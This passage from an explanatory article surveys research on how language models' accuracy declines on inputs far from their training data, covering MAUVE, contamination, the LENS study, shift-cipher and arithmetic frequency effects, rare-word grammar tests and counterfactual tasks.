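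To compare the lists, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical lists and grows as they differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,|\,R)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{R_i}.$$

Comparing P with Q directly would give infinity as soon as one cluster contained texts from only one set. Pillutla and colleagues therefore compare each list with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1−λ)Q, and let λ run from 0 to 1. Every λ gives a point

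$$\left(e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}(Q|R)},\;e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}(P|R)}\right),$$

and MAUVE is the area under the curve that these points form. It is 1 if the lists are the same.

Suppose there are only two clusters, coding and cookery. The old prompts divide 50–50 and the new ones 90–10. For λ = 1/2 the mixture is 70–30, the divergences from it are 0.116 for the new prompts and 0.087 for the old, and the point on the curve is (0.56, 0.65). If the old prompts were all about coding and the new ones all about cookery, the points would be ((1−λ)⁵, λ⁵), and the area under the curve would be 1/252, or about 0.004, which is the lowest possible score with these settings. Franca and Tong got 0.004 for a looped list of 400 common tokens, whose perplexity was close to that of real text, so MAUVE can detect a fault that perplexity misses.

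MAUVE's numerical value depends a lot on the settings. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) scored the same model on the same data and got different results when they changed the number of texts and clusters. The score was still changing at 5,000 texts. A later version, in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), also adds half a text to every cluster to smooth the counts. With 500 clusters, this adds the equivalent of 250 imaginary texts to a set that may contain only 1,000 real ones. The difference between a MAUVE of 0.6 in one study and 0.5 in another may therefore come only from the settings. Rankings within a study are more reliable, since Pillutla and colleagues found that they hardly changed between 100 and 5,000 clusters.

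There is more disagreement about how much the choice of embedding model matters. Pillutla and colleagues ranked text generators in nearly the same order with two embedding models. Franca and Tong tried five on 16 text generators, and the ranking changed substantially, whereas replacing MAUVE with another formula on the same embeddings made little difference. Pillutla and colleagues' ranking was easier to get right because they compared only GPT-2 and a similar family of models, with a few sampling methods, some of them very bad.

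### When the training data are secret

Researchers can't see how much of a commercial model's training data covers a given subject, so they have to use a public measure that should rise and fall with that amount. For programming languages, it could be the number of public code repositories (project folders on sites such as GitHub), as in work on rare languages. For historical figures, it could be the length of a Wikipedia article. These counts usually range over many orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to take the base-10 logarithm, which puts a language with a million repositories four steps away from one with a hundred.

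Such a count can misrepresent the training data in several ways. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality files, repeat the sources they prefer, and add text that other models generated. Repositories also vary in size, from ten lines to ten million. A rare language may also closely resemble a common one. A dialect that differs from JavaScript in a few keywords could have almost no repositories of its own, but the training data would still contain a great deal of relevant code.

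An open corpus can also stand in for the secret one, but the results depend on which one is used. Kim and colleagues trained models on three well-known open corpora. The two that researchers usually consider higher in quality gave the best scores on six of eight tests, and the third, older corpus gave the best scores on the other two. All three contained nearly all the words in the tests and differed mainly in how often those words appeared. An open corpus is probably good enough to separate Python from a programming language with fifty users, but it is much less reliable for ranking topics whose frequencies differ by a factor of two or three.

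### Drawing a degradation curve

Given a measure of distance from the training data, researchers can plot accuracy against it to get a degradation curve. The curve is hard to interpret because tasks far from the training data may differ from closer ones in ways other than familiarity.

Suppose researchers give a model 80 programming problems in Python, then in dialects that replace 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Python's keywords with other words. The task stays the same because every correct Python program has an exact equivalent in each dialect. The distance from the training data grows in steps, which the researchers can check by measuring whether a model's bits per byte rise with each dialect. Ordinary Python is the control. Programmers who know Python but have never seen the dialects solve the same problems with the same instructions, which shows how much harder the renaming makes the work for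 people.

If one model solves 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50% of the problems as the dialects get stranger, and another solves 90, 89, 88, 50 and 33%, both average 70%. But the first model's accuracy falls steadily by 10 points a step, while the second's hardly changes until it drops by 38 points between 10 and 15 keywords. A straight line fitted to the second model's scores falls by about 15 points a step, which hides both the flat start and the sudden drop. Researchers therefore need to report the slope and any threshold along with the average. If the programmers' accuracy drops from 90 to 80% over the same range, about 10 of the first model's 40 lost points are in line with what people lose, and the other 30 need explaining.

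Chance can easily create or hide a step of this size. With 80 problems and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. Asking for several answers to each problem, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with eight per question, reduces the error from randomness in the model's output, but not the error from which 80 problems the researchers happened to pick. Using the same problems at every step removes much of this second error, because an unusually hard problem then lowers the whole curve instead of a single point.

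Most studies test the same model on different questions. Kim and colleagues instead varied the training data and kept the questions the same, which controls for question difficulty. They ranked the documents in DCLM, an open corpus, by how much each one brought the corpus's word frequencies closer to those of seven common-sense and science tests. They then kept the top-ranked 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the documents, or all of them. For each selection, they trained three models of 1.34 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens, each with a different random seed.

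Average accuracy on the seven tests rose each time the selection was made smaller and better matched, by about 14 percentage points per bit of cross-entropy. With a second corpus, FineWeb-Edu, the gain was about 8 points per bit, and most of it came from discarding the worst-matched 20%. Accuracy on four other tests, whose words were not used in the selection, showed no such trend. This makes it unlikely that the filter had simply picked out better writing.

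The result from Kim and colleagues is strong evidence for the coverage version of the dependence claim, but only over a very short distance. On FineWeb-Edu, the whole range from random to best-matched documents covered 0.39 bits of distance and 2.7 points of accuracy. Extending a slope of 8 or 14 points per bit to a task 5 bits away would be guesswork. The models were also small base models that chose among given answers by probability, and word frequencies should matter more than usual on that kind of test. Kim and colleagues used the tests to select the documents, so they regard the gain as an upper bound.

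### Other reasons for a falling curve

The most obvious alternative explanation for a drop in performance on unfamiliar inputs is difficulty, since rare subjects are often harder. The best control is to change the training data and keep the test the same, as Kim and colleagues did, but this is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it with a commercial model. Researchers can instead pair each unfamiliar task with a familiar one of the same logical structure, as in the Python example, and test whether people find the two equally hard.

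Prompt length is easier to overlook. An unfamiliar task needs more explanation, and a model may do worse because it has to find the relevant line in a long manual. When GPT-5.4 scored 11.2% in a rare programming language, its prompts contained the language's full documentation. Researchers can control for this by making the prompts for a familiar language, such as Python, equally long, ideally with the same kind of documentation. If accuracy in Python then drops too, length is part of the cause.

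Rare words also break into more tokens. English text averages about 3.4 bytes per GPT-2 token, so 340 bytes make roughly 100 tokens. In a script or notation where every byte becomes its own token, the same content takes 340 tokens. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error at each token, it would write the short version correctly 90% of the time and the long one only 71% of the time, even if both were equally familiar. Researchers can control for this by choosing replacement words that split into as many tokens as the originals. In the Python dialects, "while" could become another common English word rather than "xqzt". Reporting bits per byte corrects the measure of distance for differences in token count, but a model still has more chances to make an error when its answer takes more tokens.

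Contamination raises accuracy on familiar questions, which makes the fall in accuracy on unfamiliar ones look steeper than it is. Researchers usually check for contamination by searching for strings that appear in both the test and the training corpus. Xu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and count how many occur in the corpus. They call a question clean if fewer than 20% of its pieces do, and dirty if at least 80% do. By this rule, up to 40% of SQuAD, a reading test, is contaminated in web crawls.

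String searches miss rewritten questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one training text with the same underlying problem for every question in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming. All the standard filters combined would have removed fewer than 1% of these pairs. Training Olmo 3 on such rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, raised its accuracy on each half by about 20 points. Its accuracy on a comparable test stayed flat, but that test was so hard that the model scored near chance on it anyway. Deleting questions with known duplicates is therefore not enough, because training on the duplicates may also raise scores on the remaining questions. It is safer to write new questions for both ends of the curve and keep them private.

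Where the training data are open, researchers can also remove the suspicious documents and train again. When Kim and colleagues did this for DCLM, the gain from their selection fell from 4.1 points to 3.4. But their filter detected runs of 13 matching words, so it would have missed most rewritten questions.

### The LENS study

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, ACL 2026) is the largest attempt so far to relate these distances to performance on real requests. Its method, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Keeping only English conversations, unique prompts and the first exchange of each conversation left 479,000 prompts with answers.

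They divided the prompts by time into 12 periods with equal numbers in each. They also divided them by user into eight groups, according to how early someone first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, and by place into nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Pairing one part as training data with another as test data gave 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. They then fine-tuned three base models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 27 different training sets, producing 81 models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. A training set typically had 10,000 prompts, or 5,000 for places, with the answers OpenAI's models had given.

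In each setting, a model trained on one part, say Tokyo, answered 100 prompts from another, say Paris. An "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on other prompts from Paris, answered the same 100 prompts. GPT-4o picked the better answer to each prompt or declared a tie.

| Division | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
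| Places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

For pairs of samples drawn at random from all the English prompts, MAUVE averaged 0.96. Places were furthest apart on all the distance measures. Perplexity barely distinguished the real divisions from random ones, and by that measure user groups were slightly closer together than random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect this is because the base models had seen so much text in pretraining that little in the prompts was hard for them to predict.

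Averaged over all settings, the models lost 73% of comparisons, which the abstract calls a "73% average loss" in performance. This is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the oracle's answer. Accuracy wasn't measured, and a losing answer may still have been good. The baseline for this figure is also well above zero, because two equally good models would each lose 42% of comparisons if 16% were ties. When the training and test data differed in time, the models lost 44%, so old training data put them at only a slight disadvantage, though the disadvantage tended to grow with the gap between training and test.

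The results for user groups and places are far more lopsided, and distance doesn't explain them well. User groups were slightly closer together than time periods by MAUVE, yet the models lost twice as often on user groups. The design must be part of the reason, because each period's oracle trained on everything up to and including that period, so much of its data came from the same months as its opponent's. When the data was divided by user group or place, the two models had no source in common.

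Near-copies may also have helped the oracles. Seegmiller and Preum made sure that no test prompt was in the oracle's training set, but when they read a sample, they found that heavy users often sent one template repeatedly with small changes. An oracle trained on a group's other prompts could therefore have trained on prompts very similar to the test prompts, a kind of contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues found string filters to miss. A user in one region who wrote hundreds of stories about the same television series would have a similar effect. Repeating the comparison after removing prompts with nearly the same meaning would show how much of the 88% comes from near-copies, which Seegmiller and Preum's study doesn't show.

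The MAUVE of 0.05 for places is close to the lowest possible score, but it may reflect a small, consistent difference. LENS represents each prompt by the average of the model's internal activations over all its tokens. Kornhardt and colleagues found that, with averaged representations of this kind, MAUVE fell almost to zero when they inserted a stray marker into otherwise normal text at a rate of 10%, and it no longer distinguished moderate damage from severe damage. Some of the measured distance between places may also come from differences in language, since one of the published examples from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English.

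A company that fine-tunes a small model on its existing customers' requests would still probably please new customers more with a model tuned on those customers' own prompts. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters didn't narrow the gap. But the oracle was also larger, as well as the model it was compared with, so this result doesn't show that larger models cope no better with unfamiliar prompts.

LENS provides much less evidence about large general models. Their developers post-train them on many kinds of requests from many places, so going from Tokyo to Paris would hardly take them outside that data. Even for the small models, the prompts were unusual only compared with a few thousand fine-tuning examples, since stories, CVs and database questions are all common in pretraining text. LENS also never compares a model's answers to familiar prompts with its answers to unfamiliar ones, so it can't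 show that any model got worse, only that another model would have done better. To measure how well a large general model handles unfamiliar prompts, researchers would have to leave it unchanged, give it prompts from every group, and grade its answers against a fixed standard, with human answers to the same prompts for comparison.

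## Accuracy on things people have written about often and seldom

An easier way to measure how accuracy falls as inputs become less familiar is to count how often items appear in a large body of text, then compare an unmodified model's accuracy on common and rare ones. An item can be a fact, a number, a word or a type of task. But rare items are often harder as well. For example, people write 10 far more often than 87, and 10 is also much easier to multiply by.

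McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, avoided much of this problem by choosing tasks whose rare version takes the same steps as the common one. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. The "embers" are traces of that training in tasks that seem unrelated to predicting text.

### One cipher with 25 possible shifts

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", which is decoded by counting back 13 places from each letter. J, for example, is the 10th letter, so counting back 13 places goes past A and wraps round to W, the 23rd. With a shift of 12, "Well" becomes "Iqxx", and anybody who can decode the first message can decode this one by counting back 12 places instead.

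In shift ciphers on the internet, a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common as a shift of 12, because forum users hide puzzle hints and spoilers with it. Shifts of 3 and 1 are also fairly common, since Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining what a shift cipher is. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this ranking by counting examples in C4, an open web corpus. They then tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences in each of the 25 possible shifts. Every prompt stated the shift and included an example.

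GPT-4 was asked to decode sentences in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift, including 2. One sentence with a shift of 12 began with "Iqxx" ("Well") and was about something nobody had exactly planned. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

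Accuracy doesn't follow frequency exactly, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in articles that explain ciphers, and shifts of 13 mostly in forum posts. A model may also learn more from an explanation than from a coded message, in which case counting how often each shift appears would be the wrong measure even in GPT-4's own training data.

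### Why a likely answer is easier to produce

McCoy and colleagues had predicted these failures from the way developers train language models. The argument is clearest in the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output}).$$

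The last factor is how likely the output would be as text without any input. With a cipher, this shouldn't matter, because P(input | output) is zero for every sentence except the right one. But a neural network learns this rule only approximately and gives wrong sentences a little probability, so the likelihood of the text still affects the answer.

Suppose the hidden message is "Well, if they don't code, so be it". A shift of 13 turns "code" into "pbqr" and "come" into "pbzr". Suppose also that the model, which decodes imperfectly, gives "pbqr" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "code" and 0.02 if it is "come", and that "come" is 100 times as likely in this sentence. Multiplying each probability by the word's relative likelihood gives 0.9 for "code" and 2 for "come", so the model puts 69% of its probability on "come", the wrong word. If the model decoded more accurately and the 0.02 were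 0.001, "code" would get 90%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models carry it out.

Accuracy should therefore fall when the correct answer is unlikely and the model is uncertain. It should also fall on rare tasks, because the model learns a rule less exactly from fewer training examples. An unlikely input should lower accuracy less often, mainly when the model needs to have seen that particular input in training.

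To test how the likelihood of the answer affects accuracy, McCoy and colleagues took sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some of the words with unlikely ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the result ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, its accuracy was 97% for ordinary sentences and 53% for shuffled ones.

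The errors also went in the predicted direction. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence before encoding it, GPT-4 gave the more natural sentence more often than the correct one, turning "otters" into "others" and "their owl" into "their own". It could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and sometimes produced famous quotations instead. For a sentence about a doctor of humanities, it gave the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. One would expect this if the cipher text had almost no effect on the answer.

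Some of the gap between 51% and 13% may have little to do with how models learn. Anyone decoding a message by hand can use its meaning to catch mistakes, but not if the words are shuffled. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to likelihood than the models, but they didn't give people the same tests.

As predicted, unlikely inputs had little effect on accuracy in most tasks. The big exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out from the name and must have seen in training.

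### Common and rare versions of other tasks

GPT-4 showed the same pattern on several other pairs of tasks in the 2023 study.

| Task | More common version | GPT-4 | Less common version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a word from a list of words | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Put English into a play language | Pig Latin, with "-ay" | 39% | Invented version, with "-uv" | 13% |
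| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order | 80% | Ascending order | 82% |

C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 was much better at sorting words into alphabetical order. C4 mentions ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions. This suggests that the gap for words isn't simply due to sorting backwards being harder.

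The calculation is less informative about reasoning because GPT-4 may have remembered some of the answers. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and articles for international readers often give both temperatures. Remembering these pairs would not help with the other formula.

The journal version added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All five models were better at making words from first letters and at sorting alphabetically. Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts well, which suggests it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13.

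In nearly all these experiments, the models had to answer without a chain of thought. McCoy and colleagues defend this by saying that they claim only that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones, and that a fair comparison needs the same prompt for both. When they let GPT-4 work through the ciphers step by step, it did much better overall, but it was still more accurate on common shifts and likely answers.

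### What reasoning training changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with rewards for solving problems through long chains of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, and most of the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks disappeared. GPT-4 had scored 76% when forming a word from the first letters of other words, and 3% when using their second letters. On the same two tasks, o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

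Differences can be hard to see when scores are near perfect, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. With unlikely sentences, it was better at a shift of 13 than at one of 12. It also used far more tokens on second letters, the rarer task, than on first letters, though its accuracy was practically the same on both.

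The likelihood of the answer affected o1's accuracy about as much as GPT-4's. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4, although o1 was far more accurate on both kinds of sentence. McCoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model still generates its chain of thought by predicting text, and it may also be more likely to produce reasoning that leads to a plausible-looking answer.

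Later models have nearly closed the gap between shifts, at least for short, common words. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper about writing better prompts, tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 25 seven-letter words in each of the 25 shifts. With a short instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, decoded 93.6% at its lowest setting for reasoning effort and 98.4% at its highest. Even if all 10 of its errors at the highest setting were on the 22 rare shifts, it decoded more than 98% of the words in those shifts. GPT-4 had scored below 3% on the rare shifts, though that test used whole sentences and no chain of thought.

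A different prompt, which told o3-mini to choose a strategy first, cut its score at the highest setting to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to wrongly formatted answers, so a low score on this test can have causes unrelated to the cipher. They used only common words, so their results also can't show whether unlikely answers are still harder. An informal test by the programming site Invent with Python (2026) can't show this either. In that test, chat models recognized and decoded a message with a shift of 13 without being told it was in code.

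The cipher results are evidence against the strong form of the coverage claim, that a model needs many examples of each version of a task. Hardly anyone writes in a shift of 17, so a model that decodes it as well as a shift of 13 has learned to count back through the alphabet by whatever number the prompt gives. Developers may have included ciphers in post-training, but that would have given the model practice at a method rather than more human text about the shift of 17.

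### Multiplying by common and rare numbers

An earlier study found an even larger gap in arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its training corpus, *The Pile*, is public, so they could count how often each number appeared in it. They showed GPT-J two solved examples, then asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. It was right 36% of the time on average, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. Even the rarer numbers appeared in the corpus on the order of millions of times.

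The most common tenth of these numbers is only about ten numbers, probably including several that are easy to multiply by, such as 1, 2 and 10. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say they may have missed other explanations. The gap was also much smaller on tasks GPT-J was good at. On addition problems, it averaged 88% with a gap of 17 points. After 16 examples, it converted decades to years perfectly, with no gap, because the task only requires putting a zero on the end.

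McCoy and colleagues found a neater way to separate how common a number is from how large it is. They had models count the items in lists. Some lists had a common number of items, and others were one or two items longer or shorter, with lengths at most half as common. A list of 30 words is no easier to count than one of 29, yet GPT-4 was much more accurate when the answer was a common number. This is good evidence that the frequency of the answer matters in itself. It doesn't show that frequency explains the full 77.6-point difference, since multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87.

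### Grammar with rare words

Frequency matters much less in grammar. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt BLiMP, a well-known test made of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They generated 1,000 pairs for each of BLiMP's 67 kinds of contrast at three levels of word frequency. The median noun, verb or adjective occurs about 11 times per million words of English in the most common set and about once per 14 million in the rarest.

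Every model assigned far lower probabilities to the sentences with rare words. But the accuracy of seven base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the set with the most common words to the set with the rarest. In the rarest set, 86% of the grammatically linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in a large corpus of American English, compared with 9% in the original BLiMP. The models were therefore nearly as accurate on combinations that people have seldom or never written.

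Accuracy fell mostly on contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical, but "Splicers weren't flounced" isn't, because "flounce" can't take an object. A reader who doesn't know the word can't work this out from a general rule. When White and Arase asked models directly whether sentences were acceptable, accuracy on one group of passives like these fell by 15 points. Accuracy held steady or rose on contrasts that depend on a visible ending, like the plural "-s". Rare words sometimes removed a misleading association, as with "the man bags", where "bags" looks like a noun.

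White and Arase also had three native English speakers judge 720 pairs. On eight kinds of contrast where models had declined, the speakers' accuracy on the pairs they were willing to answer fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest. The share of pairs on which they couldn't decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and unknown words became the main reason. On the same pairs, models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points, from 90.0% to 83.3%. The fall was only 4.2 points when White and Arase kept just the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended answer, so some of the original decline came from faulty or ambiguous sentences.

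People could decline to answer and the models couldn't, so their drops in accuracy are hard to compare. If each undecided answer counts as a coin flip, people's accuracy fell from about 90% to 75%, more than the models' did. This comparison is rough, since White and Arase chose these contrasts because models did worse on them, and each level had only 120 pairs and used different sentences. But it doesn't support the idea that rare words are a special weakness of language models. Someone who has never met "flounce" also lacks the information needed to answer the question.

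### Languages with little written text

Languages could provide a better experiment than words or numbers. Researchers can translate the same questions into English, Turkish and Telugu, which keeps the subject equally hard while the amount of training text varies enormously. If accuracy rises with the amount of text, the difficulty of the questions can't be the reason, but poor translations or scripts that break into more tokens could be. Text in a similar, better-documented language can also improve a model's accuracy, as it can for a dialect of JavaScript.

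Models can also learn a fact in one language and use it in another. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, searched for the training documents that most increased the probability of a model's answers. For factual questions in English, the documents that contained the answer were often in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. A speaker of a small language might therefore get a correct answer about a subject nobody has written about in that language, if the model can understand the question.

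A model may also fail to recognize which language a text is in. *Rashid* (2026) uses substitution ciphers, which swap each character for another, to study how models learn an unfamiliar language from the prompt. In one test, GPT-5.1 had to decipher a text and then translate it into English. When the original language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, GPT-5.1 consistently guessed that it was English. It explained non-Latin scripts as English words or letters written in other characters.

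Breaking such a cipher normally takes a lot of coded text, so the failure is not surprising. The wrong guesses were all English, the language that dominates most training data, as the Bayesian argument predicts when the evidence is weak. French is also very common online, though, so the amount of text in the hidden language can't have decided the result. Most of the puzzles of this kind that GPT-5.1 had seen were probably in English. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses this effect to find which shift models choose by default, by giving them coded messages that don't favour any particular shift.

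### Remembering an answer and remembering a method

The birthday and cipher results suggest that frequency might matter in different ways for facts and for reasoning. To compare the two directly, one would like to delete a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether its answer changes. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with an influence function,

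$$I(d)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_d .$$

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer and ℓ_d is its loss on document d. The two gradients describe how each would change if the weights moved slightly, and H describes how sharply such a move would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The score is positive if training on the document also makes the answer more probable. As a check, Ruis and colleagues removed high-scoring documents from a smaller set of training data and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

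Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from their pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the year in which a certain library opened, and 40 simple mathematical ones. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.

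A search of the sample's other documents found steps of the solution for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents had little influence. Text that showed the method had more. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, the 100 most influential documents often included a formula or code for calculating slopes. The same documents tended to help with every slope question, whatever the numbers were. Factual questions usually each depended on a different set of documents.

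The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. They chose kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the study describes how reasoning works when it succeeds but provides little evidence about harder problems, where a model might rely on remembered examples.

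If Ruis and colleagues are right, counting how often a question or its numbers appear in text is a good measure of familiarity for facts but a poor one for reasoning. For a question about finding a slope, the better measure would be how much text explains how to find slopes. The model would still depend on human writing, but one well-explained method could let it solve many problems that nobody has written down. The cipher tests also fit this explanation. GPT-4 had mostly learned three particular shifts, while the later o3-mini could apply the same method to all 25.

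## Familiar tasks with the details or rules changed

Researchers can test whether a model relies on familiar text without counting how often people write about something, which requires a large body of text. They take a task that the model does well and change something that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands it, such as the names and numbers in a word problem, its wording, or one rule, with the new rule stated in the prompt. The reasoning stays the same, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the model was relying on the familiar form of the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) states this premise strictly: real reasoning stays accurate as long as the meaning is the same, and gets worse only when the structure of the problem gets harder, a standard that people don't always meet either.

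### Addition in base 9

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. In base 9, 36 + 47 is 84. Adding 6 and 7 gives thirteen, which is one nine and four, so the last digit is 4 and the 1 is carried. Then 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8. In ordinary arithmetic the answer would be 83. The method is the one children learn at school, except that carrying starts at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned the method should get both sums right, but one that has mostly learned the answers to ordinary sums will tend to write 83 in both cases. Sums such as 21 + 34 can't be used to distinguish the two models, because the answer is 55 in both bases.

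Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 pairs of tasks like this and called the changed versions counterfactual tasks. They treat a task as a function f whose result depends on a set of background conditions as well as on the input:

$$f_{\text{base 10}}(36,47)=83,\qquad f_{\text{base 9}}(36,47)=84.$$

The changed conditions can be ones that people have already written about. There is writing about base 9, for example, but far less than about base 10. In other pairs, Wu and colleagues used a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess with the starting places of the knights and bishops swapped, chords for a guitar with a retuned string, and logical arguments from premises that contradict common sense.

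A model could also fail because it missed the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked a much easier question that depended on the same instruction, such as which number comes after 38 in base 9 (40). A model that answers correctly has at least processed the new rule.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. On most of the changed tasks the models did better than chance, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. GPT-4's accuracy fell even when it could reason step by step. The models had therefore learned something more general than the usual answers, but they also depended on methods that worked only under the usual conditions. Cipher tests from the same year look similar, since GPT-4 could decode a few common shifts and hardly any others.

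Wu and colleagues point out that one can attribute the drop to overfitting to the familiar version only if both versions are about equally hard. Addition in base 9 takes the same steps as in base 10, but most adults know by heart that 6 + 7 is 13 and haven't memorized any sums in base 9. People would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, so part of the models' drop may come from the same lack of practice.

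### Shuffled alphabets

In early 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested how well people and language models solve the same letter puzzles when the alphabet is changed. In one example shown in Science News, b and u swap places, so the alphabet starts "a u c d e" and has "r s t b v" near the end. The task is to change qrst in the same way that cdef changes to cdeg. The usual answer is qrsu, but the right answer here is qrsb, because b follows t in this alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also used alphabets made of symbols. According to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate in these tests when the alphabet changed, while people did about as well as before.

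A larger follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), used progressively less familiar alphabets, with 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place. It also included comprehension checks like those of Wu and colleagues. The models mostly passed the checks, but people still scored higher than every GPT model on the puzzles.

The dispute had begun the year before, when Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could solve analogies without special training. *Response* (2023) suggested that GPT-3 was partly reciting its training data, and changed the letter puzzles to make them less likely to appear there. Some of the new puzzles used an alphabet that was out of order and also required moving a letter forward by more than one place. Both GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these.

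Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that such puzzles test counting as well as analogy. With a shuffled alphabet, the model has to find a letter's position in a list and count on from there. GPT-4 did this badly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with analogy. It did roughly as well as people when they let it write and run code, but about as badly as the critics had found when they didn't.

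GPT-4's result with code is a good answer to the charge that it couldn't see the analogy, because the code only counts, and GPT-4 still had to work out what to count. The result doesn't remove the dependence on the familiar alphabet, though, where GPT-4 could do without counting because it had read "r s t u" many times. The comprehension checks are also a problem for Webb and colleagues' argument, since a model that can name the next letter in a new alphabet should have little trouble with puzzles that move a letter by one place. But anyone using a model that can run code will care more about the result with code. The 2026 paper leaves open whether high scores on such puzzles come from reasoning about relations or from learned patterns.

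### School mathematics with new numbers

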